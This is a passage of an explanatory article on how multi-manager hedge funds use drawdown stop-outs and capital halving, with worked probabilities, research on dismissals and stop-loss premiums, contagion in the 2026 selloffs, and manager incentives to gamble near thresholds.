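But skill can fade as competitors copy a trade or the market adapts to it. A manager who has made $300m and then loses that skill could lose $375m before reaching a limit measured from the first allocation. Measuring from the peak gives more weight to recent results. CXO Advisory, a site that summarises investment research, calls rules of this kind reasonable for anyone who believes that strategies tend to degrade. Engineers use a closely related method, the CUSUM test, to detect when a factory process has gone wrong.

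Even then, detection is slow. If a manager's edge disappears on the day the book reaches its peak, the stop-out comes 2.3 years later on average. If the manager starts to lose money as fast as they used to make it (a Sharpe ratio of −1), the stop-out still takes about a year.

### What halving the book does

Under Millennium's reported rule, a manager trades at half size for the last 2.5% of losses before the stop-out. Suppose the firm measures losses from the peak and restores full capital only when the book regains that peak. When the firm halves the capital, the manager is $50m below the peak and $25m above the stop-out.

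For a manager with no skill, only the distances matter. The peak is twice as far away as the stop-out, so the chance of hitting the stop-out first is two in three. Halving the book slows everything down but leaves the odds unchanged. For a skilled manager, the chance of regaining the peak first is:

(1 − e⁻ᵃ) / (1 − e⁻³ᵃ), where a = 2S × 2.5% / s

With a Sharpe ratio of 1, a is 1 at full size and 2 at half size, because halving the book halves its volatility. The chance of a stop-out before a new peak therefore falls from 33% to 13%. The last two columns of the table give the average time to a stop-out over the manager's whole career at the firm.

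| Sharpe ratio | Stop-out before a new peak, full size | Stop-out before a new peak, half size | Average time to stop-out, never halved | Average time to stop-out, halved at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 2.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.5 | 49% | 33% | 4.0 years | 10 years |
| 1 | 33% | 13% | 8.0 years | 28 years |
| 2 | 13% | 2% | 50 years | 390 years |

Halving a manager's book therefore limits losses and also makes the stop much better at separating skill from luck. At full size, an unskilled manager who is 5% down is twice as likely to be stopped out as one with a Sharpe ratio of 1, and five times as likely at half size. A smaller book takes longer to reach either the stop or a new peak, and over a longer period a steady edge matters more relative to random movements. For managers who lose money on average, halving raises the chance of a stop-out before a new peak, from 81%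 to 91% at a Sharpe ratio of −0.5.

Halving the capital of an unskilled manager who is 5% down lengthens the average time until the outcome is decided from six months to two years. A manager with a Sharpe ratio of 1 spends about 19 months at half size and makes about $40m less than a full-sized book would be expected to make. The fund can avoid most of that cost by giving the freed capital to another good book, but if the capital sits idle, the rule lowers the fund's profits.

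Firms may restore the capital before the portfolio regains its old peak. CXO Advisory describes a rule that halves an allocation after a drawdown and restores it once the portfolio has recovered half of the loss. On the example book, restoring the capital at that point instead of at the old peak raises the risk of a stop-out from 13% to 16% for a manager with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and doesn't change it for an unskilled manager. The rule keeps most of the benefit of halving and returns the skilled manager to full size sooner.

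These figures are hard to reconcile with Millennium's reported turnover, which implies an average stay of five to seven years. A book with 5% volatility under the halving rule would need a Sharpe ratio of only about 0.1 to 0.25 to last that long on average. Some managers probably do have Sharpe ratios that low, but stays are also shorter because many managers leave without a stop-out, and others run more volatile books or lose money faster than a bell curve predicts.

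### The triple penance rule

Once a manager has lost money, the firm also has to decide how long to wait for a recovery. Bailey and López de Prado show in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule* that if returns are independent and follow a bell curve, recovering from the worst loss at a given confidence level takes three times as long as reaching it.

The rule comes from following one unlucky path. On the example book, expected profit after t years is $50m × t, and the volatility of that profit is $50m × √t. At each date, a manager with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has a 5% chance of having done worse than:

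$50m × t − 1.645 × $50m × √t

At first the second term dominates, because the square root of a small number is larger than the number itself. The result falls to its lowest point, a loss of $34m, after about eight months. Then the first term catches up, and the result returns to zero after about 32 months, 24 months after the low. The recovery takes three times as long as the fall for every manager, because a higher Sharpe ratio shortens both periods in the same proportion.

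A manager who is $34m down and expects to make $50m a year should recover in about eight months on average, the same time the loss took to build up. The 24-month figure applies only to a manager whose luck stays bad enough to remain on the one-in-twenty path. Losses of this size are also more common than the 5% suggests, because that figure applies to each date separately. The chance of falling $34m below the starting point at any time is about 26%.

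López de Prado uses the rule to explain why firms often allow their best managers larger losses, even though a good manager is less likely to fall far behind. In his example, a firm willing to wait up to two years for a recovery would let a manager who expects to make $10m a year lose $5m, and one who expects to make $15m with the same volatility lose $7.5m. Millennium reportedly applies the same percentage loss limits to everyone.

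He also proposes replacing the loss limit with a limit on the time to recovery. From the size of a loss, the time it took and the manager's expected profit, he calculates how long a manager with that much bad luck would take, counting from the start, to get back to zero. The answer is 2.4 years whether the example book is $30m down after six months or only $10m down after two years. Neither loss would trigger a 5% loss limit, though the second manager was expected to make $100m in those two years and has made nothing. The method's weakness is that it takes the expected profit as given, when two years without a profit should make the firm doubt that figure.

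### When losses come in runs

These calculations all assume that one period's result does not affect the next. In real books, a bad month may make another more likely, for instance when many funds are slowly selling the same shares. This pattern, called serial correlation, makes yearly volatility higher than an estimate scaled up from monthly figures.

If the correlation between one month's return and the next is 0.2, a book that appears to have volatility of 5% and a Sharpe ratio of 1 really has volatility of about 6.1% and a Sharpe ratio of about 0.8. Its average time to a 7.5% drawdown drops from eight years to a little over three.

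Bailey and López de Prado estimate that ignoring serial correlation understates the possible losses of hedge fund strategies by as much as 70%. A firm that sets its threshold expecting to dismiss one skilled manager in 20 might therefore dismiss far more. They estimate that some funds may be firing more than three times as many skilled managers as they are willing to accept.

That estimate may not apply to a multi-manager fund. According to CAIA, an association for professionals in alternative investments, Bailey and López de Prado's draft used monthly values of hedge fund indices from 1990 to 2013. Many hedge funds hold assets that rarely trade and report smoothed prices for them, which creates serial correlation in their reported returns. A pod that trades large companies' shares and values them every day should have less of it.

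With serial correlation, recovery in the index data also took as little as 1.6 times as long as the fall, instead of the three times given by the triple penance rule. CAIA concludes that good managers can often recover in a tolerable time and that funds may lose out by dismissing them too quickly. Urbani (2013), in *Ignoring serial auto-correlation may understate hedge fund volatility by more than 30%*, attributes the lower ratio to the higher volatility of serially correlated funds, which can carry them back up faster. But the lower ratio is only partly good news, because serial correlation also makes the fall deeper and longer.

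Landolfi's simulations compare several trading styles with the same Sharpe ratio and volatility. Results for a market-neutral book, the kind multi-manager funds prefer, stay within about 7% of the simple model's on every measure. The simple model is much less accurate for a book that makes many small gains and takes occasional large losses, as when a trader sells insurance against market falls. Such a book's median worst drawdown over three years is slightly smaller than in the simple model, but its one-in-ten drawdown is about a third larger, so most of these managers look safer than they are. Landolfi chose the settings to represent typical styles and did not fit them to any real fund.

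He finds a much larger effect when a book's results drift in the same direction for years. With moderately strong persistence, the one-in-ten drawdown is 2.8 times as deep. Most of the increase arises because the usual square-root rule for estimating yearly volatility from daily returns fails for such books. A risk office could detect part of the problem by also measuring volatility over longer periods.

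The simple model can fail badly in a crisis. Portfolio Optimizer's *Trading Strategy Monitoring* applied Rej and colleagues' method to American shares from 1871 to 2022. It calculated that a drawdown of up to about 27% is ordinary, but that one as deep as that of the 2008 financial crisis had a probability of about 0.002%. Market-neutral books avoid much of that kind of loss but not all of it, and a manager who is stopped out in a crisis may simply have held what everyone else was selling.

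### What happens after a dismissal

If dismissals identified bad managers, those dismissed should go on to perform badly, or at least worse than their replacements. Goyal and Wahal (2008) tested this in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors*, using data from 1994 to 2003 on about 3,400 plan sponsors, the organisations that run pension funds and endowments. According to CXO Advisory's summary, an earlier draft covered 8,204 decisions to hire an investment firm and 910 to fire one.

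The sponsors hired firms that had beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but on average these firms did not beat them after being hired. The firms they dismissed mostly went on to match their benchmarks, and in some cases did better. Goyal and Wahal found that sponsors who replaced one firm with another would have earned about the same by keeping the old one.

Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2020) found similar evidence in *Choosing Investment Managers*, which examined how sponsors placed $1.6tn between 2002 and 2017. Past returns and personal connections between sponsors and investment firms both influenced the choice. The firms they chose later earned significantly less than the firms they could have chosen instead.

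Multi-manager funds have some advantages over these sponsors. They see every trade, so they can check whether a profit came from picking the right shares or from a rising market, and they control the book's risk while the manager is trading. Sponsors also dismiss firms for many reasons besides poor returns, so the studies don't directly test loss limits.

Still, using years of returns to choose between professionals did not help the sponsors. There seems to be no public study that follows portfolio managers after a stop-out and compares them with their replacements. Without one, outsiders can't tell how many of Millennium's dismissals were mistakes. The firm may not know either, since it stops seeing a manager's trades when he or she leaves.

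## What do stop-outs do to the fund and to markets?

A firm could gain from its stops even if it often dismissed skilled managers by mistake, as long as the stops raised its returns or saved it from much larger losses. The effect on returns depends on what the closed books would have earned next.

### When stopping pays

Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, worked this out for a simple rule. An investor holds a portfolio, moves all the money into a safe asset such as cash when recent losses pass a threshold, and returns once the portfolio has a good enough day or month. Kaminski and Lo call the resulting change in the average return the *stopping premium*. The rule changes nothing while the investor holds the portfolio, so only the time spent out of it matters:

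stopping premium = p × (return on cash − the portfolio's average return while the investor is out)

Here p is the share of time the investor is out of the portfolio. Suppose a fund applies such a rule to the $1bn book with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is expected to earn 5% a year above cash, and the rule keeps the fund out of the book a fifth of the time. The momentum and mean-reversion returns in this table are invented for illustration.

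| How the book's returns behave | Yearly return above cash while the fund is out | Stopping premium |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | +5% | −1% a year, or −$10m |
| Momentum (losses tend to follow losses) | −3% | +0.6% a year, or +$6m |
| Mean reversion (gains tend to follow losses) | +10% | −2% a year, or −$20m |

If returns are unpredictable, a loss doesn't change what the book can be expected to earn next. The book would have gone on earning its usual 5% above cash, and the fund gives that up while it is stopped out. Kaminski and Lo prove that the premium is always negative in this case, as long as the portfolio earns more than cash on average.

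Momentum can make the premium positive, but only if it pushes the book's expected return after a loss below the return on cash. With the monthly correlation of 0.2 from the previous section, a book that loses 5% in one month has an expected loss of about $7m in the next, so the fund would gain by staying out. The month after that has an expected profit of $2m, which the fund would miss if the stop were still in place.

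Mean reversion is a concern for multi-manager funds that use stops, because many market-neutral trades are bets that two prices which have moved apart will come back together. If the prices move further apart, the manager loses money but the trade has more to gain from then on, so a stop closes the book when its expected profit is highest.

Kaminski and Lo also tested stop rules that switched from American shares to bonds after losses, using daily futures prices from January 1993 to November 2011. Over monthly intervals, one version raised the return by 1.5% and cut volatility by 5%, improving the Sharpe ratio by as much as 20%. Some of that gain probably came from the bonds, which tended to do well after long falls in shares, so a fund that moved to cash would have missed that part.

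Moving to a safer asset lowers volatility even when it also lowers returns. For a fund with leverage of ten, the lower volatility may be worth the lost return.

### A less favourable test

Samir Varma, who runs an asset management firm, tested drawdown rules on nearly three decades of data for dozens of exchange-traded funds and published the results in the *Journal of Portfolio Management* in November 2025. Such rules sell after a fixed fall, commonly 10% to 20%. He reports in an essay about the test, *The Stop-Loss That Stops Gains*, that the rules rarely helped.

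The typical failure was a series of small losses. An investor sells after a 10% fall, misses the recovery, buys back in and sells again at an 11% loss. Together the two sales have cost the investor about 20%, even if the market has returned to its starting point.

Such rules did not improve results for American shares either, though these seem to offer the best case for them. Severe drawdowns in the S&P 500 were up to seven times as common as a bell curve predicts. A fund of Japanese shares had a somewhat similar pattern, and a fund of British shares had no clear pattern.

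Varma then tested drawdown rules on pairs of funds, buying one and shorting the other, which is closer to what a pod does. The rules appeared to help over the pairs' full histories, but most of the pairs earned very little over that time, and the rules mainly limited losses on trades that nobody had good reason to hold. Most of the benefit disappeared in the periods when the idea behind a pair was relevant.

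Varma calls this benefit an illusion, but a multi-manager fund could reasonably want it, because the fund doesn't know in advance which managers have an edge. A rule that limits losses on managers without one is useful even if it does nothing for the others. His essay gives the direction of these results but not the returns at each threshold, so it is hard to judge how much the rules cost.

Varma also found a flaw in the common practice of ranking performance by return divided by worst drawdown. When the return is negative, a deeper drawdown improves the ratio. If two managers both lose 4% in a year, one with a worst drawdown of 4% scores −1 and one with a worst drawdown of 8% scores −0.5, so a firm using this ranking could cut the manager with the smaller drawdown. Between 21 February and 23 March 2020, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by a third, yet the ratio placed the period only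 in the 25th percentile. He proposes multiplying the return by the drawdown when the return is negative, which put the 2020 crash in the bottom 0.2%.

### Stopping a trader instead of an asset

Kaminski and Lo assume that the portfolio's average return doesn't change and is higher than the return on cash. A firm can't assume this about a new manager because it doesn't know how skilled the manager is. A loss is therefore a reason to expect less from that manager in future, even if each day's result is independent of the last.

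In the previous section's group of 100 managers, half with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and half with no skill, a 7.5% drawdown limit removed 52 within three years, including 14 skilled ones. The removed books had an average expected profit of about $13m a year above cash, which the fund would give up if it closed them and held cash. If it instead gave the capital to new managers from the same pool, whose average expected profit is $25m, it would gain about $12m a year per book compared with keeping the old managers.

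The fund must subtract from that gain the cost of selling the old positions, the returns lost while the capital sits idle and the cost of the new hire. John Curtice's alleged $50m package would use up four years of the gain. Most hires presumably cost far less, but a firm with good replacements ready will gain much more from its stops than one that has to search for them.

The gain also shrinks in a market-wide crisis. If one manager loses 7.5% in a quiet month, lack of skill is a likely explanation. But if 30 managers lose that much in the same week, it is more likely that they all held what other funds were selling, so dismissing them does less to improve the average skill of those who remain. A mistaken dismissal can also be hard to reverse, because the manager may be working for a rival by the next day, whereas an investor who sells an exchange-traded fund too early can buy it back.

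### Why losses run past the threshold

A stop triggers selling but doesn't cap the loss, because the final loss depends on the prices the firm gets when it sells.

Prices can jump before anyone can act. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, fell 6.4% and the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, according to cash.ch's *Marktchaos* (2026), a Bloomberg report in German. Goldman Sachs estimated that funds that buy and short technology shares lost more than 4% that day, Reuters reported. A book already down 4% that lost another 4% would pass both of Millennium's thresholds in one day, before the risk office could halve it.

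Pods usually carry less market exposure than those funds, but a market-neutral book can also lose money quickly. If the $500m of shares that a manager owns fall by 3% while the $500m sold short rise by 2%, the book loses $25m, enough to take it from the cut to the stop-out. This loss is eight times the book's ordinary daily volatility. If returns followed a bell curve, such a day would be practically impossible, but it can happen when many funds with similar positions close them at the same time.

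Limits on single positions do more than stops to contain losses from a sudden move in one company's share price. Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the week to 20 November 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*. Quant Enthusiasts gives 3% of a manager's book as a typical maximum for one position. A manager with that much of a $1bn book in Nvidia would have lost about $7m on the holding.

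Selling without pushing prices down also takes time, about eight days for an average holding in Fundamental Edge's example. If the $1bn book shrinks steadily over eight days, the profit or loss during the sale has a standard deviation of about $5m in ordinary markets, and about $20m if volatility is four times as high.

The sales themselves add to the loss. If they gradually push every price 1% against the manager, the book trades at prices half a percent worse on average, which costs another $5m. With some bad luck in a volatile market, a stop-out that began at a loss of $75m could therefore end at $100m. Selling faster would leave less time for the market to move but push prices further.

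The firms don't publish the final losses on books they close, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. The $900m loss at two Millennium teams in February 2025 may be an example.

### How one book's sales become another's losses

A manager who closes a book exits part of it before prices have moved the full 1%. Another manager who still holds the same positions loses the full 1%, or $10m on a $1bn book, which can be enough to push that second book past its own threshold.

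Suppose four managers, A to D, each run $1bn in the same positions, and every $1bn of sales moves prices 1% against the remaining holders. A is down 7.5%, and the firm closes A's book. B, C and D have each lost less than 5%, and none would have reached the cut threshold if prices had not moved.

| Book | Loss at the start | After A closes | After B halves | After C halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4.2% | 5.2%, so it halves | | |
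| C | 3.7% | 4.7% | 5.2%, so it halves | |
| D | 3.2% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 5.2%, so it halves |

In this example, one stop-out leads to $2.5bn of sales without any new information about any company. The numbers are invented, and in practice other investors would buy some of the shares as they became cheaper. The four books could also belong to different firms, and a risk office can see how much its own teams' holdings overlap but not what rival firms hold.

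Independent books were the whole case for the multi-manager structure, so it matters how much of the benefit a small correlation removes. For N equal books, each with volatility s, and with the same correlation r between every pair, the volatility of the total, as a share of total allocated capital, is:

s × √(r + (1 − r)/N)

The second term under the root is the part that diversification can remove. It shrinks toward zero as the fund adds books. The first term stays however many books there are. This is what it means for 100 books with volatility of 5% and a Sharpe ratio of 1, in a fund with leverage of ten:

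| Correlation between books | Volatility of all positions | Volatility of investors' money | Fund's Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% | 10 |
| 0.05 | 1.2% | 12% | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 36% | 1.4 |

A correlation of 0.05 is too weak to notice by comparing two managers' results, but it more than doubles the fund's volatility. Hiring enough managers to run 1,000 books instead of 100 would lower the volatility at that correlation only from 1.2% to 1.1%. The formula doesn't depend on who runs the books, so it would also apply to copies of one AI model that trade alike.

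Real funds seem to keep the correlation between their books very low in ordinary times. Multi-strategy funds had volatility of 6.7% over the five years to mid-2026. If their books resemble those in the example and their leverage is between six and ten, the average correlation would be about 0.01 to 0.04. It can rise in a crisis, when forced sales like those in the example make separate books lose money together. A fund that chose its leverage for a correlation of 0.02 could then be several times as volatile as it planned.

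### August 2007

The best-known case of such a chain happened in the week of 6 August 2007, when many quantitative funds, which use statistical models to buy and short hundreds of stocks at once, lost large sums. Because the funds' trades were secret, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo studied the losses by simulating a simple market-neutral strategy that buys recent losers and shorts recent winners. The simulated strategy lost nearly 7% in three days, then regained most of that on the fourth.

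Khandani and Lo concluded that a multi-strategy fund or a bank's trading desk had probably liquidated a large portfolio quickly, perhaps to meet a demand from its lenders. The sales hurt other funds with similar positions, and those funds' stop-loss and deleveraging rules then led to more sales. This remains a hypothesis because they couldn't identify the first seller, but the quick rebound is hard to explain if bad news about the companies had caused the losses.

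A fund that closed out its positions on the third day sold near the lowest prices and missed the recovery. Forced selling creates momentum while it lasts and mean reversion once it ends, so the stopping premium is positive for the funds that sell first and negative for those that sell last.

### The losses of 2026

In March 2026, war in the Middle East shook energy, bond and stock markets at the same time, and some funds known for steady returns lost money. Balyasny and ExodusPoint reportedly fell by more than 4% each. But Engineers Gate, which had lost heavily earlier in the year, was up 0.5% for the month by 20 March, according to Bloomberg.

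October was worse for the industry as a whole. Doubts about spending on AI set off a fall in technology shares, and an unexpected election result in Brazil and worries about French government debt added to the losses. The spread between the large funds was wide:

| Fund | October 2026 | January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Walleye | −5.9% | −6.8% |
| Balyasny | −3.4% | −2.7% |
| ExodusPoint | −2.4% | +1.6% |
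| Millennium | −2.3% | +5.7% |
| D.E. Shaw Composite | +0.7% | +16% |
| Citadel Wellington | +1.7% | +15.3% |

Most of these figures come from cash.ch, but the Walleye figures come from a Brazilian report, Veja's *Walleye Capital perde 5,9% em outubro e devolve dinheiro a investidores* (2026). If Walleye were as volatile as the average multi-strategy fund and its returns followed a bell curve, it would have a month this bad about once in 240 years, but it had one at least as bad in March 2020.

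Goldman Sachs tracks three groups of funds: those that pick shares by studying companies, those that pick them with computer models, and multi-strategy funds. From the pandemic until the end of 2025, the three groups never all fell by more than 0.8% on the same day, according to The Business Times' *Global hedge funds hammered by AI sell-off this week*. In 2026 they all fell by more than that on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October. Zhen and Sen's *Hedge fund returns worsen this week as tech selloff deepens* reported that all three lost more than 1% in a day a week after the October fall. Part of that month's loss came from shares the funds had sold short, which rose as other funds hurried to buy them back.

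PivotalPath saw a high and growing overlap among the positions of the ten largest multi-strategy firms, according to Reuters. One reason was that many apparently unrelated trades had come to depend on AI. The Hindustan Times gave the example of a manager who buys copper futures to balance a colleague's investment in data-centre companies, even though the price of copper also depends on how many data centres get built. Another reason was the firms' size, since the ten of them have to find enough different investments for more than $2tn.

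### Walleye and Engineers Gate close teams

Walleye announced on 5 November that it would return some of its investors' money and dismiss a substantial part of its equity team, including its head, Anil Gondi. It would still invest in shares through outside managers. The October loss was one reason for the decision. Chief executive Will England also told investors that the internal equity business had done worse than the outside managers since 2023, so Walleye had apparently tolerated weak results for nearly three years and acted after one very bad month.

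Walleye had grown from $4bn at the end of 2023 to $17bn, according to the columnist Marc Rubinstein (2026) in *متاعب صناديق التحوط تكشف مخاطر الأموال الساخنة* (in Arabic). Far more money was therefore exposed to that month than to the good years before it. Rubinstein says this is common because investors give a fund the most money when its returns are at their best.

With staged allocation, a firm can also lose money on a manager whose overall return is positive. If a manager makes 10% on $200m in the first year and the firm then raises the allocation to $1bn, a 5% loss in the second year costs $50m. The manager's two-year return is 4.5%, but the firm has lost $30m.

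Engineers Gate was down about 5.5% for October by the 23rd. It then dismissed most of its Synthesis team, which combined computer models with company research and held about 14% of the firm's positions, according to *A Hedge Fund Drawdown Is Not a Credit Recalibration* (2026), an article on the trade site HedgeCo.Net. Greg Eisner, who leads Engineers Gate, told clients that the team's performance over 18 months had not been good enough. Eighteen months is short for that judgment, because even a team with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would have an expected t-statistic of only 1.2.

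Eisner also wrote that multi-manager funds repeatedly rush out of the same positions in times of stress, which worsens the losses, and that Engineers Gate wants to hold different positions at those times. None of these accounts mentions a numerical threshold for either firm. They and Millennium's withdrawals from outside managers that month are better evidence of how firms generally cut teams after large losses than of how a 7.5% rule works.

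Lenders can force a fund to sell even if it has no stop of its own. Arini, a London credit fund with concentrated positions, reportedly had to sell debt with a face value of more than $2bn after its banks demanded more collateral. Reports of its October loss range from just over 12% to 19.7%.

### Did the funds' selling make the market fall further?

Hedge funds sold a great deal, and AI's share of their books fell from 47% in June to 32% by 9 November. In the first week of November, funds that trade shares cut risk at the fastest pace in more than a decade, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*. Veja cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that managers sold about $20bn of technology shares over two weeks.

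Goldman believed that the selling had added to the turmoil, according to Dagens PS's *Hedgefonderna blöder efter börsraset* (2026), a Swedish report. The Hindustan Times argued that the funds were not to blame for the crash of 5 November, citing data from the bank UBS that showed they had sold more on six other days in the previous month. Both could be right if the funds helped push prices down in October and had little left to sell by the time of the crash.

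Ken Griffin is sceptical of this explanation. In October he joked on television that he had seen the entire industry cut its leverage to zero at least 10,000 times in ten years, and said that people like this answer because it frees them of responsibility. Griffin owns Citadel, one of the largest hedge funds, and has an obvious interest, but Rubinstein thinks he may have a point. About a third of Citadel's capital is under a rolling two-year lock-up, and withdrawals of the rest face limits and penalties, so withdrawals rarely force it to sell.

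A lock-up addresses only part of the concern. It restricts withdrawals by investors, but it doesn't prevent sales under the fund's own loss limits or stop a bank from demanding more collateral.

A chapter of the International Monetary Fund's October 2026 report on financial stability compared the shares most heavily exposed to crowded hedge fund positions with those least exposed. During periods of stress, the crowded shares' volatility was about 10 percentage points higher and their falls from peak to trough were about 4 points deeper, according to Market Business News. Shares also fell further if the funds holding them had more leverage or had investors who tended to withdraw at the same time. The effects were strongest where crowding and leverage occurred together.

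This fits the chain of sales described above, but it doesn't prove that stops were responsible. Hedge funds may crowd into companies that are already riskier, and the reported figures don't separate sales triggered by a loss limit from sales to repay lenders or investors.

The danger extends beyond shares to government bonds. Hedge funds held 9% of the American government bond market, up from 4% in 2022, according to Reuters' *IMF says hedge funds' market footprint growing, merits closer scrutiny* (2026). The IMF warned in April that frequent supply shocks were making bonds less likely to gain when shares fall, which raised the risk that funds would have to cut their positions in both at once. It has since called for better data on funds' borrowing, closer monitoring by the banks that lend to them and targeted measures where the weaknesses are concentrated.

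### Did early cuts spare the funds worse losses?

The main defence of tight limits is that a fund that sells early has less to lose later. Two market falls in November 2026 tested this argument. On the 5th, the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% and multi-strategy funds lost 1.4%. In the week to the 20th, the Nasdaq Composite fell 10%, its worst week since March 2020, and hedge funds in general lost a little over 3%.

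JPMorgan estimated that hedge funds also lost 3% in October, when the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.6%. For each percentage point that technology shares fell, the funds therefore lost about 0.45% in October and about 0.3% in the bad week of November. The lower rate in November is what one would expect if the cuts had worked, but the comparison is rough because one figure covers a month and the other a week, the two indices differ slightly, and most of the funds in the estimate don't use the multi-manager structure.

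The cuts also had a cost. Many funds reduced their positions before the American elections, then bought shares back during the rally on 4 November. The crash a day later caught them, and they sold again, according to John Flood of Goldman Sachs. Varma found the same series of small losses with exchange-traded funds. Nobody has published an estimate of what the funds would have lost or gained by keeping their positions throughout, so whether the cuts saved money overall is unknown.

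The selling may not be over. By 20 November, share-trading funds had cut their net exposure to about its April 2025 level, close to the lowest since before the pandemic. But JPMorgan's analysts thought positions were still larger than they usually are when a wave of selling ends.

Funds with money to spare can profit from others' forced sales. In July, Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, nearly collapsed after losses on AI shares led lenders to demand more collateral. Citadel bought a large part of the fund's AI shares, which helped Citadel's main fund gain 5.9% that month, according to cash.ch. A firm whose own risk limits had forced it to sell in the same week could not have made that trade.

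## How do traders respond to the thresholds, and can they game them?

Managers know roughly where the thresholds are, and they can respond by changing how much care they take, how much risk they run and, in the worst cases, what they report. The calculations so far leave this out, because they assume that a manager trades the same way however large the loss. Some of these responses help the firm, because a manager who fears losing capital has a reason to be careful.

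### Why a clean record should earn more capital

Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2010), in *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, asked how an owner should treat a manager whose carelessness could cause rare but very large losses, whether from industrial accidents or in finance. In their model, a project earns a steady profit but suffers large losses at random. A careful manager makes these losses less likely but can't rule them out. The owner sees every loss but not how much care the manager took. The manager can't cover these losses, so the owner bears them and can only take away the manager's future pay.

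The best contract follows from this in a few steps, which are easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose that neglecting the risks of a $1bn book saves its manager effort worth $1m a year, and raises the rate of large losses from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. The manager will take care only if each loss costs them, in expected future pay, at least:

$1m / (0.3 − 0.1) = $5m

Suppose the manager's expected future pay at the firm is worth $12m. After one large loss, the firm stops paying bonuses, and the value falls to $7m. The firm doesn't have to shrink the book, because it can still threaten to take another $5m. If a second loss soon follows, only $2m is left, so the firm can no longer threaten to take $5m. It therefore cuts the book to $400m. Neglecting a book of that size saves the manager only $0.4m a year, so the threat of losing $2m is again enough to deter neglect.

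The value of the manager's future pay recovers while there are no losses, as the next bonus gets closer. If the manager discounts the future at 10% a year, that value takes about three and a half years without a loss to rise from $7m back to $12m. The firm enlarges the book when the value passes a certain level, and starts to pay bonuses at a higher level. It waits to enlarge the book because a larger book makes neglect more tempting, so the manager must first have enough future pay to lose.

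A multi-manager fund meets several of the model's assumptions. It sees profits and losses every day but can't fully observe how careful a manager is, it bears the losses, and it can shrink a book quickly. The prospect of more capital also seems to be a strong incentive. *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers* (Lim, Sensoy and Weisbach, 2016) estimates that, for the average hedge fund, the future fees from new money attracted by good results are worth at least 1.4 times as much to the manager as the direct rewards (performance fees and gains on the manager's own stake). The figure is for independent funds, but a pod manager's future bonuses depend on capital in much the same way.

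The model's other assumptions fit multi-manager funds less well. The owner in the model commits to the contract permanently, whereas Millennium withdrew its money from Pamalican after eight months without a reported loss. A manager who could lose the book at any time for reasons unrelated to performance has less future pay to protect, and so less reason to be careful. The model also assumes that only this manager can run the project and that the owner already knows how good they are, but a multi-manager fund can hire replacements, and much of its difficulty is finding out who is skilled.

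The model's contract never closes the project outright, whereas Millennium reportedly halves a manager's book and then dismisses the manager. Biais and colleagues note that the best contract does eventually close the project in related models, where profits fluctuate constantly rather than being hit by rare, large losses. Ordinary trading losses look more like those constant fluctuations. The argument for shrinking a book and keeping its manager is strongest for rare, large losses, which drawdown stops also handle worst.

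### Gambling near the stop-out

A manager close to dismissal could cut risk to survive, or take more, hoping to recover quickly. Consider the $1bn book again, after the firm has halved it because of a 5% drawdown. The manager is $50m below the peak and $25m above the stop-out, and the book's yearly volatility is now $25m. Suppose the manager adds bets that have no expected profit and double the volatility to $50m.

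| Manager | Yearly volatility | Chance of a new peak before the stop-out | Average time until either | Chance of a new peak within six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio of 1 | $25m | 87% | 19 months | 3% |
| Sharpe ratio of 1 | $50m (gambling) | 51% | 6 months | 24% |
| No skill | $25m | 33% | 24 months | 0.5% |
| No skill | $50m (gambling) | 33% | 6 months | 15% |

If the firm is patient, gambling is a bad idea for a skilled manager. Unskilled managers have the same odds whether or not they gamble, and gambling gets them the result sooner, so they have the least reason to avoid it, even though they are the ones the firm least wants to gamble. But if the firm is likely to lose patience within six months, gambling greatly improves even a skilled manager's chance of recovering in time.

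This may explain why theory and evidence appear to disagree. *The Economics of Hedge Funds* (Lan, Wang and Yang, 2011) models a manager who cares only about expected income, not risk. That manager still borrows less after poor results, because the fund's survival is worth so much in future fees. Most of the manager's pay in the calibrated model comes from the management fee, a percentage of the fund's assets collected even in a bad year. A pod manager has a salary, but it typically counts as an advance on a share of profits, so keeping the job without recovering the losses is worth less.

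*Tournament Behavior in Hedge Funds* (Aragon and Nanda, 2012) found that managers tended to take more risk after poor results. This tendency was significantly weaker when the fund faced little immediate danger of liquidation, when the manager had a lot of their own money in it, or when performance pay depended on a high-water mark. A high-water mark is the highest value the fund has reached, which it must exceed before the manager earns more performance fees.

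The usual terms at a multi-manager fund resemble only the last of these, because the firm carries a manager's losses forward against later bonuses, much like a high-water mark. But the manager is in immediate danger of losing the book, and the money at risk belongs mostly to other people. Aragon and Nanda's results therefore suggest that a tight stop could encourage the gambling it is meant to limit.

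The high-water mark may also give less protection after a large loss. *Effort, Risk and Walkaway Under High Water Mark Contracts* found that as funds fell further below their high-water marks, their expected returns dropped, their returns became more variable and more of them closed. Some of the extra variability may come from the turbulent markets that caused the losses, so it doesn't prove that the managers were gambling. None of these studies covers pods, whose managers have much less freedom to choose their risk.

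The multi-manager fund's main defence is that its managers lack this freedom. Doubling the volatility of a halved book would mean running it at 10% instead of 5%, and a risk office that monitors positions in real time should notice within a day. John Curtice reportedly lost his job at Millennium well before he reached a loss threshold, because he took too much risk, although it is unclear from the reports whether he was trying to recover losses.

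Volatility limits are weaker against bets on a single event. The shares of a company awaiting a court ruling may barely move for months and then jump 30% in a day. A manager who needs to make $50m could place several such bets without pushing the book's measured volatility over its limit. Caps on single positions restrict this, as long as the risk office recognises when positions in different companies depend on the same event.

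Excessive caution is harder to prevent. A manager who is down 4% might halve the book voluntarily to stay away from the threshold. The firm can give the unused capital to someone else, but it can't easily make a frightened manager take good risks.

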